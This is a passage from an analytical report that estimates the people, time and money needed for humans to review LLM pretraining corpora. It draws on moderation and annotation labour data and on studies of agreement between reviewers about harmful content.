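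In November, several Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change was going badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. Others complained that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users then have more trouble getting the mistake fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made fewer mistakes than people and found more violations, and that users can appeal. Both accounts could be true, because the employees were describing hard cases and Meta was quoting averages.

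These cuts would help a developer who wanted to hire reviewers, because thousands of people with relevant experience are losing their jobs. But vendors do most of the recruiting, training and supervision that a review operation needs, and they will be harder to find if their largest customers leave.

### The people who label data for AI

AI companies already pay a separate workforce of data annotators to read text. Annotators label examples, rank models' answers, and write better answers for models to learn from. Some developers employ annotators directly, but the work usually passes through a chain of companies. The developer writes a specification and hires a vendor. The vendor may pass some of the work to a subcontractor or to its own platform, which recruits the workers, often as freelancers.

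Google's arrangement is typical. It pays GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to have people rate its models' answers. The *Guardian* and *Wired* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic employs some of these raters directly and gets others through subcontractors. A rater hired through a subcontractor may not know what the work is for, and the developer may not know who did it. That would matter in curating a pretraining corpus, because a developer who disagrees with a batch of decisions needs to find out how the reviewers understood the instructions.

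The number of data labellers is even less certain than the number of moderators. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work, which includes designers, programmers, translators and anyone else who finds work through an online platform. People sometimes quote those numbers as if they counted only data labellers.

Revenue gives a better idea of scale. Reuters reported in 2025 that two of the largest vendors, Surge AI and Scale AI, took in over $1 billion and about $870 million respectively in 2024. At $12.50 an hour, a price OpenAI paid for work in Kenya in 2021, all that revenue would have bought about 94,000 person-years of labelling. At $85 an hour, roughly what experts now earn, it would have bought fewer than 14,000. The actual amount of labour was probably between the two, since vendors sell both kinds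 of work and keep part of the money.

The industry has moved quickly towards more expensive workers. Early annotation was mostly simple work, such as drawing boxes around cars in photographs, and models can now do much of it. Developers increasingly want people who can find the error in a proof or a legal argument. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 generalist annotators, a third of its annotation team, and announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. GlobalLogic built up a team of about 2,000 "super raters" for Google, including teachers, writers and people with doctorates.

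Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI models, had more than 30,000 experts on its roster in October 2025 and was paying them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. Even if it paid that much every day of the year, it would buy only about 4,000 person-years of work, so most of the experts evidently work for Mercor a few hours a week, around other jobs.

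That is encouraging for a developer who wants virologists to look at a few thousand flagged papers, because the hiring channel exists and specialists sign up for occasional work, but much less so for anyone planning to have experts read technical text full time. The 4,000 person-years also covered every profession Mercor recruits from, including lawyers, doctors and bankers, so only a small part would be useful for judging a virology paper.

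### How much one person gets through

Social media moderators work quickly because posts are short. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), Casey Newton of The Verge described a Facebook moderator in Phoenix who spent less than 30 seconds on each item and handled up to 400 a day. According to Paul Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), a report from New York University, users and software flagged about three million items a day on Facebook, which then had about 15,000 reviewers. If people had looked at every flagged item, each reviewer would have handled an average of about 200 a day.

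Those rates are a poor guide to reviewing web pages, which take longer to read. A closer comparison is a project that OpenAI commissioned in late 2021 from Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. Sama's workers labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for toxic text. Billy Perrigo described the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (*Time*, January 2023). The filter was mainly for checking ChatGPT's output, but Perrigo noted that it could also help remove toxic text from future training data, so this is one of the few documented cases of paid human review connected to corpus filtering.

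About three dozen workers took part, in three teams, one for each subject. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Perrigo relied on contracts, payslips and interviews with workers, and Sama disputed some of what he found:

| | Perrigo's account | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150–250 | 70 |
| Average time for each passage | 2–4 minutes | nearly 8 minutes |
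| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32–2.00 | $1.46–3.74 |
| Price to OpenAI per passage, at $12.50 an hour | $0.45–0.75 | $1.60 |

The times and prices per passage are calculated from the other figures, assuming OpenAI paid for all nine hours. A worker doing 230 shifts a year would label between 16,000 and 58,000 passages, depending on whose count is right.

Whichever count is right for Sama, the lower one is probably safer to apply to a web corpus. The average document in Reflection's corpus, before its quality filters, had at least 1,100 tokens, or about 825 words. To review 250 of those in nine hours, someone would have to read about 380 words a minute without a break, well above the 240 or so that most adults manage. Reading 150 documents at an ordinary pace would take the entire shift, leaving no time to think about them. Reading 70 would take a little under half the shift, leaving the rest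 for decisions, breaks and checking the instructions.

Reviewers can save time by skimming, since many pages are obviously harmless after two sentences. But a reviewer who skims a forum thread could miss one dangerous post near the end.

The project was also small. The contracts were worth about $200,000, but because Sama ended the work eight months early, OpenAI put the value of the partnership at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 pays for 12,000 hours of work, or seven and a half person-years. In that time, reviewers would have labelled 200,000 to 330,000 passages at the pace the workers reported, or about 93,000 at the pace Sama reported. A corpus of ten billion documents has at least 30,000 times as many items, though either total would make a respectable training set for a filter.

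### What the work pays

The gap between the $12.50 that OpenAI paid and the $1.32–2.00 that workers took home was one of the most widely reported parts of Perrigo's story. The most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then worth about $170, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. They could earn a little more by meeting targets for speed and accuracy. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality analysts. A developer's budget has to use the higher figure, since someone has to supervise the reviewers and check their work.

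Pay depends much more on where people live and what they know than on how unpleasant the material is.

| Work | Place and date | Pay to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text for OpenAI | Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32–2.00 an hour after tax, which Sama disputes |
| Moderating social media for a contractor | Ghana, 2025 | roughly $0.50–1.90 an hour |
| Moderating Facebook for a contractor | Phoenix, 2019 | about $15 an hour |
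| Rating AI answers as a generalist | United States, 2025 | from $16 an hour |
| Rating AI answers as a "super rater" | United States, 2025 | from $21 an hour |
| Expert work through Mercor | mostly professionals, 2025 | over $85 an hour on average |

The Ghanaian range is converted from monthly pay that the *Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in April 2025. The basic wage was about £64 a month, and performance bonuses could bring the total to about £243. The Phoenix figure comes from Newton's article, and the two American rates for rating AI answers come from the *Guardian*'s article on GlobalLogic.

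A person-year of 1,600 hours costs $20,000 at the price OpenAI paid Sama. For the same hours, an American generalist at $16 an hour earns $25,600 and an expert at $85 an hour earns $136,000, before the vendor adds its charges. Sama's price was at least six times the worker's take-home wage. The multiple is probably smaller for American workers, because the cost of supervisors and software doesn't rise in proportion to wages.

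Sama's price is also five years old, and it was paid for people with general training to judge English text of the two kinds that moderators already know, illegal and abusive. A developer could probably still hire reviewers for such text at close to that price. For hazardous science, the expert rate of $85 is more realistic, but it may be too low, because it is an average over many professions and few people can tell a dangerous laboratory method from a routine one.

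## What reviewing a whole corpus would take in people, time and money

Mendu and colleagues called human review of a whole corpus "infeasible". Reading every document once in a corpus the size of Qwen3's would take roughly 1.2 million person-years. If the world has 100,000 content moderators, that would occupy all of them for twelve years.

### The basic calculation

The formula is

person-years = documents × minutes per document × reviewers per document ÷ (60 × 1,600),

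where 60 × 1,600 is the number of minutes in a person-year. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The corpus has 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3's did, and no text appears in it twice.
- The average document has about 1,220 tokens, or 915 words. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on an English web corpus with 409,935,485 documents and about 500 billion tokens, which gives that average. At the same length, 36 trillion tokens make 29.5 billion documents.
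- Reviewers read 238 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and arrived at that average for adults silently reading English non-fiction. A document then takes about 3.8 minutes.
- One reviewer reads each document.
- Other languages and computer code take as long to read as English prose.

Multiplying 29.5 billion documents by 3.8 minutes gives about 1.9 billion hours, or 1.2 million person-years.

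Differences in reading speed alone could raise or lower that estimate considerably. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Brysbaert, which puts the total between 0.9 and 1.6 million person-years. People who read English as a second language are slower, and a developer trying to keep wages low would hire many of them. The estimate also leaves reviewers no time to make a decision. Sama reported a rate of 70 passages a shift for its work for OpenAI, and at that rate the job would take 1.8 million person-years.

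Reviewers could skim instead. The Facebook moderator in Phoenix handled up to 400 items a shift, and other reports on social media moderation give both lower and higher figures. Former YouTube moderators described quotas of 100 to 300 items a day, according to Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*. A former Facebook moderator wrote in The New Republic of making 500 to 700 decisions a day. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed a TikTok moderator in Colombia whose target was 900 videos, at about 15 seconds each.

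At 400 documents a shift, full review would take about 320,000 person-years, which is close to the least labour that could count as having a person look at every document. Reviewers would have only about a minute for each document, and would have to read nearly 900 words a minute to finish the average one. One psychologist whose work Brysbaert reviews put the speed of scanning a page for particular words at 650 words a minute. Reviewers would therefore judge most documents by the title and a few sentences, which might be enough for a recipe or a hotel listing, but not for a long forum thread.

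### What it would cost

The highest-paid moderation work considered here pays nine times as much as the lowest-paid. The Colombian moderator's basic salary was 1.2 million pesos a month, or about $3,200 a year at the exchange rate of the time. Newton reported that a Facebook moderator in Arizona earned $28,800 a year. In wages alone, reading the whole corpus once would cost $3.8 billion at the Colombian rate and $34 billion at the American rate.

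A developer would pay much more than that, because vendors also charge for management and overheads. At the rate OpenAI paid Sama, a person-year costs $20,000. Foxglove (2021), a campaign group summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the contractor Accenture received about $50 an hour for each moderator in the United States, while the moderator earned about $18. At $50 an hour, a person-year costs $80,000.

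*The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, the Irish Times' reprint of the same investigation, reports that Facebook's contracts with Accenture were worth at least $500 million a year and that Accenture employed more than a third of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers. As a rough check, that comes to about $100,000 a year per reviewer, though the contracts covered other services too.

The cost also depends on how the developer runs the project. If two people read each document independently, to catch each other's mistakes, the labour doubles. Reviewers also leave, and their replacements need training. If everyone gets three weeks of paid training and half the workforce is replaced within the year, training adds about 10%.

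| Kind of full review | Person-years | Cost at $20,000 each | Cost at $80,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 documents a shift, one reviewer | 320,000 | $6.4 billion | $26 billion |
| Read in full, one reviewer | 1.2 million | $24 billion | $95 billion |
| 400 a shift, two reviewers, with training and turnover | 710,000 | $14 billion | $56 billion |
| Read in full, two reviewers, with training and turnover | 2.6 million | $52 billion | $208 billion |

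The research firm Everest Group projected that the entire content moderation industry would be worth $8.8 billion in 2022. Reading the whole corpus once at the lower price would cost almost three times as much.

### Reading only what a filter flags

Reviewing only the documents that a filter flags costs far less than reviewing the whole corpus, but the savings depend on the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of their models. A list of suspicious terms flagged 8.42% of the documents in their corpus. They then ran a classifier on those documents and removed only the ones it scored above 50%, which made up 0.94% of all documents.

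Applied to 29.5 billion documents, those two shares give very different workloads:

| Share flagged | Documents to review | Person-years at 400 a shift | Person-years if read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.42% | 2.5 billion | 27,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.94% | 280 million | 3,000 | 11,000 |

At 400 documents a shift and $20,000 a person-year, reviewing the long list would cost $540 million and the short list $60 million. The short list is cheaper partly because the classifier clears documents that a person would otherwise have checked. Any hazardous documents it clears enter the corpus without human review.

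The estimate for this subject should probably use experts' pay rather than moderators'. At the expert rate of $85 an hour, reviewing the short list would cost about $410 million, excluding any vendor fee, even if each reviewer got through 400 documents a shift. It would also take 3,000 person-years from a very small profession. For comparison, Mercor's experts in all fields combined supply at most about 4,000 person-years annually. A pace of 400 a shift is also implausible for scientific papers, because specialists would have to read them closely.

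These estimates cover only biology, and a developer would probably also want filters for chemical weapons, hacking and several other hazards. If five subjects each produced as many flags as biology and each needed its own specialists, review at 400 documents a shift would take 135,000 person-years for the long lists and 15,000 for the short ones. Overlap between the lists wouldn't save much, because a document flagged under two subjects would need two specialists.

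Reviewing abusive text takes less expertise, but there is a lot of it. Mendu and colleagues found that 3.9% of FineWeb was toxic. If a filter flagged the same share of a 36-trillion-token corpus, reviewers would need 12,500 person-years to check it at 400 pages a shift. If the filter also flagged the harmless pages on sensitive subjects, they would need 46,000.

Auditing a random sample would cost a tiny fraction of what reviewing the whole corpus would. One reviewer could read 10,000 documents in about 640 hours, for $8,000 to $32,000. The sample doesn't have to grow with the corpus, so auditing 36 trillion tokens costs no more than auditing one trillion.

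### How corpus size, document length and language change the estimate

Full review would take about 33,000 person-years of reading per trillion tokens, or 9,000 if each reviewer read 400 documents a shift. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models, both called Metis-1.6, that were trained on a fixed corpus of 805 billion tokens. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose main pretraining phase used 30 trillion tokens. The table compares these two corpora with three mentioned earlier.

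| Corpus | Tokens | Person-years if read in full | Person-years at 400 a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metis-1.6 | 0.8 trillion | 26,000 | 7,200 |
| Beam, unique text only | 13.7 trillion | 450,000 | 120,000 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 560,000 | 150,000 |
| MAI-Thinking-1, main phase | 30 trillion | 980,000 | 270,000 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 1.2 million | 320,000 |

For a corpus with a given number of words, document length doesn't change how long it takes to read everything. But an estimate that assumes a fixed number of documents per shift depends heavily on document length, which makes it misleading. O'Brien and colleagues also trained on a smaller mixture of web pages, encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and practice questions that averaged only 560 tokens per document. At 400 documents a shift, a 36-trillion-token corpus of documents that short would need 700,000 person-years.

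At the other extreme, Microsoft AI got 3.65 trillion tokens from at most 620 million PDF files, or at least 5,900 tokens per file. A reviewer needs nearly 19 minutes to read one such file, so nobody can review 400 in a shift, the rate at which a corpus made up entirely of these files would need only 66,000 person-years. For long documents, only the estimate based on words makes sense.

Neither estimate works well for code, because reviewers would have to be programmers and 238 words a minute is a reading speed for prose. Microsoft AI assembled 7.4 trillion tokens of code, mostly from public GitHub repositories.

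Outsiders also cannot calculate how many reviewers each language would need. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation for 41 model releases against a set of disclosure requirements. Of these releases, 37 met the requirement on the size of the training data, but only two met the one on languages and three met the one on domains.

Suppose a language supplies 0.1% of a 36-trillion-token corpus. Reading all of that text would take about 1,200 person-years, and reviewing even 8.42% of it at 400 documents a shift would take 27. For comparison, Meta reported only three moderators for Estonian. A developer could probably hire 27 Estonian speakers for a year, but it would have to do something similar for dozens of other languages.

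### Is full review impossible?

The case against full review usually amounts to a remark about the number of tokens. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Unless a person looks at every document, too much harmful text will stay in.
2. A leading developer's corpus contains tens of billions of documents.
3. There aren't enough people to review them.
4. No developer could afford to pay those people.
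5. They couldn't finish before training has to start.

The size of the corpus is not seriously disputed, at least for developers who train on 30 trillion tokens or more, but the other premises are less certain.

**People.** Full review would need 1.2 million reviewers, several times as many people as the moderation industry employs. It might still be possible to find them, since that is less than 1% of the World Bank's lowest estimate of the number of online gig workers, 154 million. But most gig workers have never reviewed anything, and they would need supervision. With one team leader for every 20 reviewers, the project would need about 60,000 team leaders, which is several times the number of people who review posts for Facebook and Instagram.

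A shortage of people makes full review of ordinary English text very hard to organise, but not impossible. The shortage is harder to fix for hazardous science and less common languages, because higher wages can't produce thousands of virologists or Maltese speakers within a year.

Small developers could not afford a full review. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000. Reading their main corpus once would take about 16,000 person-years and cost $330 million at the lower price, nearly 700 times the value of that contract.

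The largest developers are in a different position. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). At that rate, one full reading at $24 billion would take a little over four months' revenue, and the most expensive version in the table, at $208 billion, would take about three years' revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, so it had no profits to pay for either. But it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and $24 billion is less than 3% of that.

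A company of that size could pay for full review if it believed the result was worth as much as the computing it would have to give up, but it is hard to see why it would. Reviewing only the biology word list's flags, at 400 a shift and the lower price, would cost about three days' revenue, and the company could spend the remaining $23 billion on better filters or other safety work.

Pretraining a large model can take about a month. Meituan pretrained a model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, according to its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), and Arcee AI finished pretraining Trinity Large in 33 days. A developer would need about eight million reviewers to read 20 trillion tokens in 30 days.

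Reviewers wouldn't have to work that fast, because they could start as soon as the crawler collected the first pages. They would have until the text became older than the developer was willing to accept. Microsoft AI published its report on MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. The model's web pages ran up to September 2025, its PDFs to December 2025, and its books and journals to March 2026. The company had to clean the data, train the model and test it in the nine months between the last web pages and the report.

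A developer would need 2.4 million reviewers to read a 36-trillion-token corpus once in six of those months. The world's 100,000 moderators would take twelve years, or more than three at 400 documents a shift, and the model's training data would not cover anything that happened in the meantime. Hiring more people would reduce the delay but worsen the shortage of supervisors and specialists. Together, the time and people required are the strongest part of the case against full review.

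The premise that people must look at every document receives the least attention, although the other premises matter only if it is true. It is probably false for abusive text, since models seem to tolerate a few percent of it in their training data. Even reviewing every document might not be enough to catch planted text. The premise is most plausible for hazardous technical knowledge, where small misses seem to matter. But in a full review at 400 documents a shift, laypeople would have about a minute for each virology paper, and there is little reason to expect them to find what a good filter misses.

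### Ways to shrink the job

Developers reuse text, so they could spread the cost of reviewing it over several models. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained on 10 trillion tokens and then on another trillion selected from the same corpus with a stricter quality filter. Reviewers who had approved the first corpus would have had nothing new to read for the second stage. If a developer kept an approved corpus and replaced a tenth of it each year, the reading would fall to about 120,000 person-years annually after the first review, or 32,000 if each reviewer read 400 documents a shift. The existing industry could supply the smaller amount of labor.

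The first review would still cost as much, and its approval could become outdated because reviewers wouldn't have checked for kinds of dangerous text that researchers identified later. Developers could share the cost of a common corpus, but they treat their data as a competitive advantage. Microsoft AI, for example, used no open training datasets and doesn't publish the full list of its own sources, partly for competitive reasons.

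Some developers also reuse models. Ling-2.6's developers upgraded an earlier model instead of training from scratch, according to *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li and colleagues, 2026). Solar Open 2 likewise began with part of its predecessor's weights. Reusing a model saves review work if people already reviewed the text it learned from. If they didn't, the new model may inherit what the old one learned, and reviewing only the new text won't remove it.

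Reviewers could also save labour by applying one decision to many documents, such as near-copies, but developers have usually removed most of these already. Microsoft AI, for example, deletes exact copies, close copies, pages generated from the same template, and independently written documents with nearly the same content. The token counts used here are mostly for text that has already had this kind of cleaning, so reviewers would save little by looking for more duplicates.

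Reviewers could save more time by judging whole websites. Microsoft AI already excludes some by name, including those on the US government's list of notorious markets for pirated goods. Spending half an hour on each of a million websites would take about 310 person-years. If those judgments decided 80% of the documents in the corpus, reading the rest would still take about 240,000 person-years. They would have to decide more than 90% of documents for 100,000 moderators to be able to read the rest in a year.

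Reviewing whole sites might work for piracy or pornography, which tend to be concentrated on particular sites. It would be much less useful for hazardous science, because the papers appear in respectable journals alongside thousands of harmless ones. Large forums are just as mixed. A reviewer who approves a site after half an hour has also seen only a small sample of it, so most of its documents would enter the corpus unread.

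The most effective way to reduce the work is to train on less text. The world's 100,000 moderators could read about three trillion tokens once in a year. For a corpus the size of Metis-1.6's, one reading would take 26,000 person-years and cost about $530 million at the lower price. That is a huge sum for a small developer, but a large company could staff the project.

Cutting a corpus from 36 trillion tokens to three trillion so that people could check what remained would probably make the model worse. It would discard more than nine tenths of the text, nearly all of it harmless. Microsoft AI found that larger models benefit less from additional training when the corpus has too little new material, because they exhaust it sooner.

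A developer could also keep the large corpus and have people review only the text used in the last part of training, when many developers switch to a smaller selection of better text. For Metis-1.6, this final phase used 40 billion tokens of technical prose, proofs, competition mathematics and reference documentation. Having one person read each document would take about 1,300 person-years, or $26 million at the lower price. But by then the model would already have learned from the other 95% of its corpus.

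## How far reviewers agree on what is harmful

Even a developer who could hire enough reviewers would need them to largely agree. Otherwise, whether a document enters the corpus would depend partly on who reviewed it.

Reviewers nearly always agree that ordinary text is harmless, but they agree much less about which documents are harmful, especially when their instructions are short. This is easy to overlook because the simplest measure of agreement mostly reflects the ordinary text.

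### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of documents that two reviewers label the same way. It looks high whenever one label is rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 1% of documents at random would agree on about 98% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is raw agreement and *c* is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each reviewer uses each label, then

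kappa = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag 50 of 1,000 documents, and 25 of their flags fall on the same documents:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| First reviewer passes | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

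They agree on 950 documents, so raw agreement is 95%. By chance, both would flag a document 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so *c* is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only 0.47.

Fleiss' kappa does the same job for three or more reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha also works for any number, even if some documents have more labels than others, and it starts from disagreement:

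alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

*RedactionBench* (2026) gives the version of alpha for yes-or-no labels. With *n* labels in total, *H* of them "harmful" and *S* "harmless", expected disagreement is 2*HS* / (*n*(*n* − 1)). Observed disagreement is the sum of 2*hs* / (*m* − 1) over all documents, divided by *n*, where *m* is the number of labels on a document, *h* of them harmful and *s* harmless. In the example, 100 of the 2,000 labels are harmful. Each of the 50 disputed documents adds 2 to the sum, so observed disagreement is 0.05. Expected disagreement is about 0.095, and alpha is again 0.47.

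The reviewers agreed on 95% of documents overall, but kappa is only 0.47 because 925 of the documents were ones that neither reviewer flagged. If both reviewers flag the same share of documents, *q*, and *o* is the share of each reviewer's flagged documents that the other also flagged, then kappa is (*o* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). For a rare category, *q* is close to zero, so kappa is close to *o*. A kappa of 0.47 here therefore means that about half of the documents one reviewer flagged were not flagged by the other. If each reviewer had flagged 500 documents and they had still agreed on 95% overall, they would have shared 475 flags, and kappa would be 0.90.

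Kappa can be low even when reviewers are accurate, if few of the documents are harmful. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, making their mistakes independently. If a third of the documents are harmful, their kappa is about 0.72. If 4% are harmful, it drops to 0.36, because a larger share of their flags are false alarms, which rarely fall on the same documents. Their raw agreement rises slightly, from 88% to 90%.

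Real studies show the same effect. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), three people labelled social media posts for signs of AI-generated content. They agreed 94.7% of the time on two of the signs, but alpha was 0.48 for one and −0.02 for the other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. In all four, raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45. With only 100 texts in a set, changing one label could move alpha a lot. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends looking at raw agreement as well as alpha.

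On a common scale for agreement between reviewers, which appears in *Stay on Topic, Please* (2021), scores from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" and scores from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm.

Disagreement between reviewers can matter more to an audit than sample size. In the example above, 2.5% of the documents count as harmful if both reviewers have to flag them and 7.5% if one flag is enough, and sampling more documents would not narrow that range.

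### Posts and chatbot answers

Most studies of agreement use short texts. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) looked for personal attacks in discussions among Wikipedia users. At least ten crowd-workers who had passed a test labelled each of about 116,000 comments. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was still only 0.45, even though two thirds of the comments came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Among the blocked users' comments, 17% were attacks, compared with 0.9% in a random sample.

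Reviewers have agreed even less about hate speech. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, collected German tweets about refugees by searching for hashtags that people often used as insults. Six researchers who knew the usual definitions of hate speech worked in pairs to label the tweets and reached an alpha of 0.38. In a follow-up survey, 56 people judged 20 tweets each, and about half of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the question and the group, and showing the definition did not consistently improve agreement.

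People seem to agree somewhat more about the safety of chatbot answers. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 college-educated crowd-workers labelled about 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, averaging 3.3 labels per pair. They agreed 81.7% of the time. Because 55% of the labels were "unsafe", chance agreement was only about 51%, so kappa was roughly 0.63. That is higher than the invented reviewers' 0.47, even though the crowd-workers' raw agreement was much lower. When the same workers ranked answers by harmlessness, they agreed only 61% of the time.

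Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked. In *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), three people labeled each of 1,725 prompts and answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for whether the model had refused, which is close to a question of fact, but 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the answer was harmful.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far more raters than usual. It had 123 Americans rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, then excluded 19 of them for poor work, leaving 104. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. Adding more laypeople would probably not have closed the gap, since 104 is already enough to cancel out most individual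 mistakes.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, and it comes closest to what reviewers of a full dataset would face because it includes random samples. Trained native speakers sorted 540,000 tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, using detailed rules based on Twitter's own policy. Three people read each tweet. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. They also labelled a subset of the tweets for scams and adult content. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, but average kappa across the languages was 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams, which were rarer and harder to recognise.

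Results are similar for images. For *AnimalFarm* (2026), two people labelled pictures of cartoon-like characters as hateful or not. They agreed on 96% of the pictures, with an alpha of 0.56, and mostly disagreed about ambiguous details, such as a choice of colour or an animal's clothing. A third person settled the disputes and labelled about two thirds of the disputed pictures hateful. If a similar share of disputed documents in a corpus is harmful, keeping all of them would leave a lot of harmful text in the corpus.

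### Web pages and specialist text

The best evidence about actual training data comes from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, in which two experts labelled 491 web pages and reached an alpha of 0.77. That is high for this kind of work, though just under Krippendorff's stricter threshold. Both experts had more than five years' experience judging harmful content, and they discussed their disagreements to improve the guidelines.

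Their result would probably not hold for a whole corpus. A language model first searched a million pages for possible harm, and the researchers then picked pages to cover every category, so the set had a far higher share of harmful pages than ordinary web text. As the calculation above showed, the same two people could have a much lower alpha on a random sample even if they judged pages just as well. Most moderators also have less experience than these two and less time to talk.

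None of these studies measured agreement among specialists labelling hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity text. Specialists might agree fairly well on whether a laboratory method would work but still disagree about whether publishing it is dangerous, because that depends on how much is already public and how skilled the likely reader is. Studies of insults are little help in predicting how often specialists would agree, so a developer should have at least two specialists label the same few hundred papers before hiring many.

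### Why reviewers disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues discarded the ratings of 19 people, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known cases in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if the annotator missed any. Such checks add little to the cost of reviewing, but most of the studies behind the scores above used them, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

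Unclear rules probably matter more. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested this by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20 and giving everyone the same 200 tweets from an existing hate speech dataset.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
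| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no better agreement than personal opinion, which fits what Ross and colleagues found with Twitter's definition. People who get only a definition seem to rely on their own views. With detailed guidelines, agreement was as high as between the two experts on web pages, but it might be lower on ordinary text, where hateful posts are rare. Tonneau and colleagues also used detailed rules, with three categories instead of two, and agreement reached only 0.50.

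Writing such rules is a big job. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. The rules also have to fit the purpose of the labels. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to check a dataset in which people had marked the better of two answers. The model classified 82% of the preferred answers as unsafe. The labellers may have done nothing wrong, since a preferred answer only had to be safer than the other one.

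Two careful groups can also apply different rules to the same item. The BeaverTails annotators judged each question and answer together, so a dangerous question followed by a refusal counts as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that the same item would count as harmful in many other datasets because of the question alone.

The remaining disagreements are real differences of judgement. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Race made less difference. Black participants gave these posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale of offensiveness, and white participants gave them 3.59. In a second experiment with 571 posts and 173 people, the link with racist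 beliefs was weaker but in the same direction.

More conservative participants were also more likely to see African American English as toxic. Reviewers with similar views would make the same mistakes, so a developer who hired only such people might get a high kappa and still remove a lot of harmless text by Black writers.

Sincere disagreement is hard to tell from error in a single set of labels. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two by estimating how consistently each person would label the same item and treating the inconsistency as noise. When they compared a toxicity classifier with each person's stable opinion instead of the majority's, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that many people held stable opinions that differed from the majority's.

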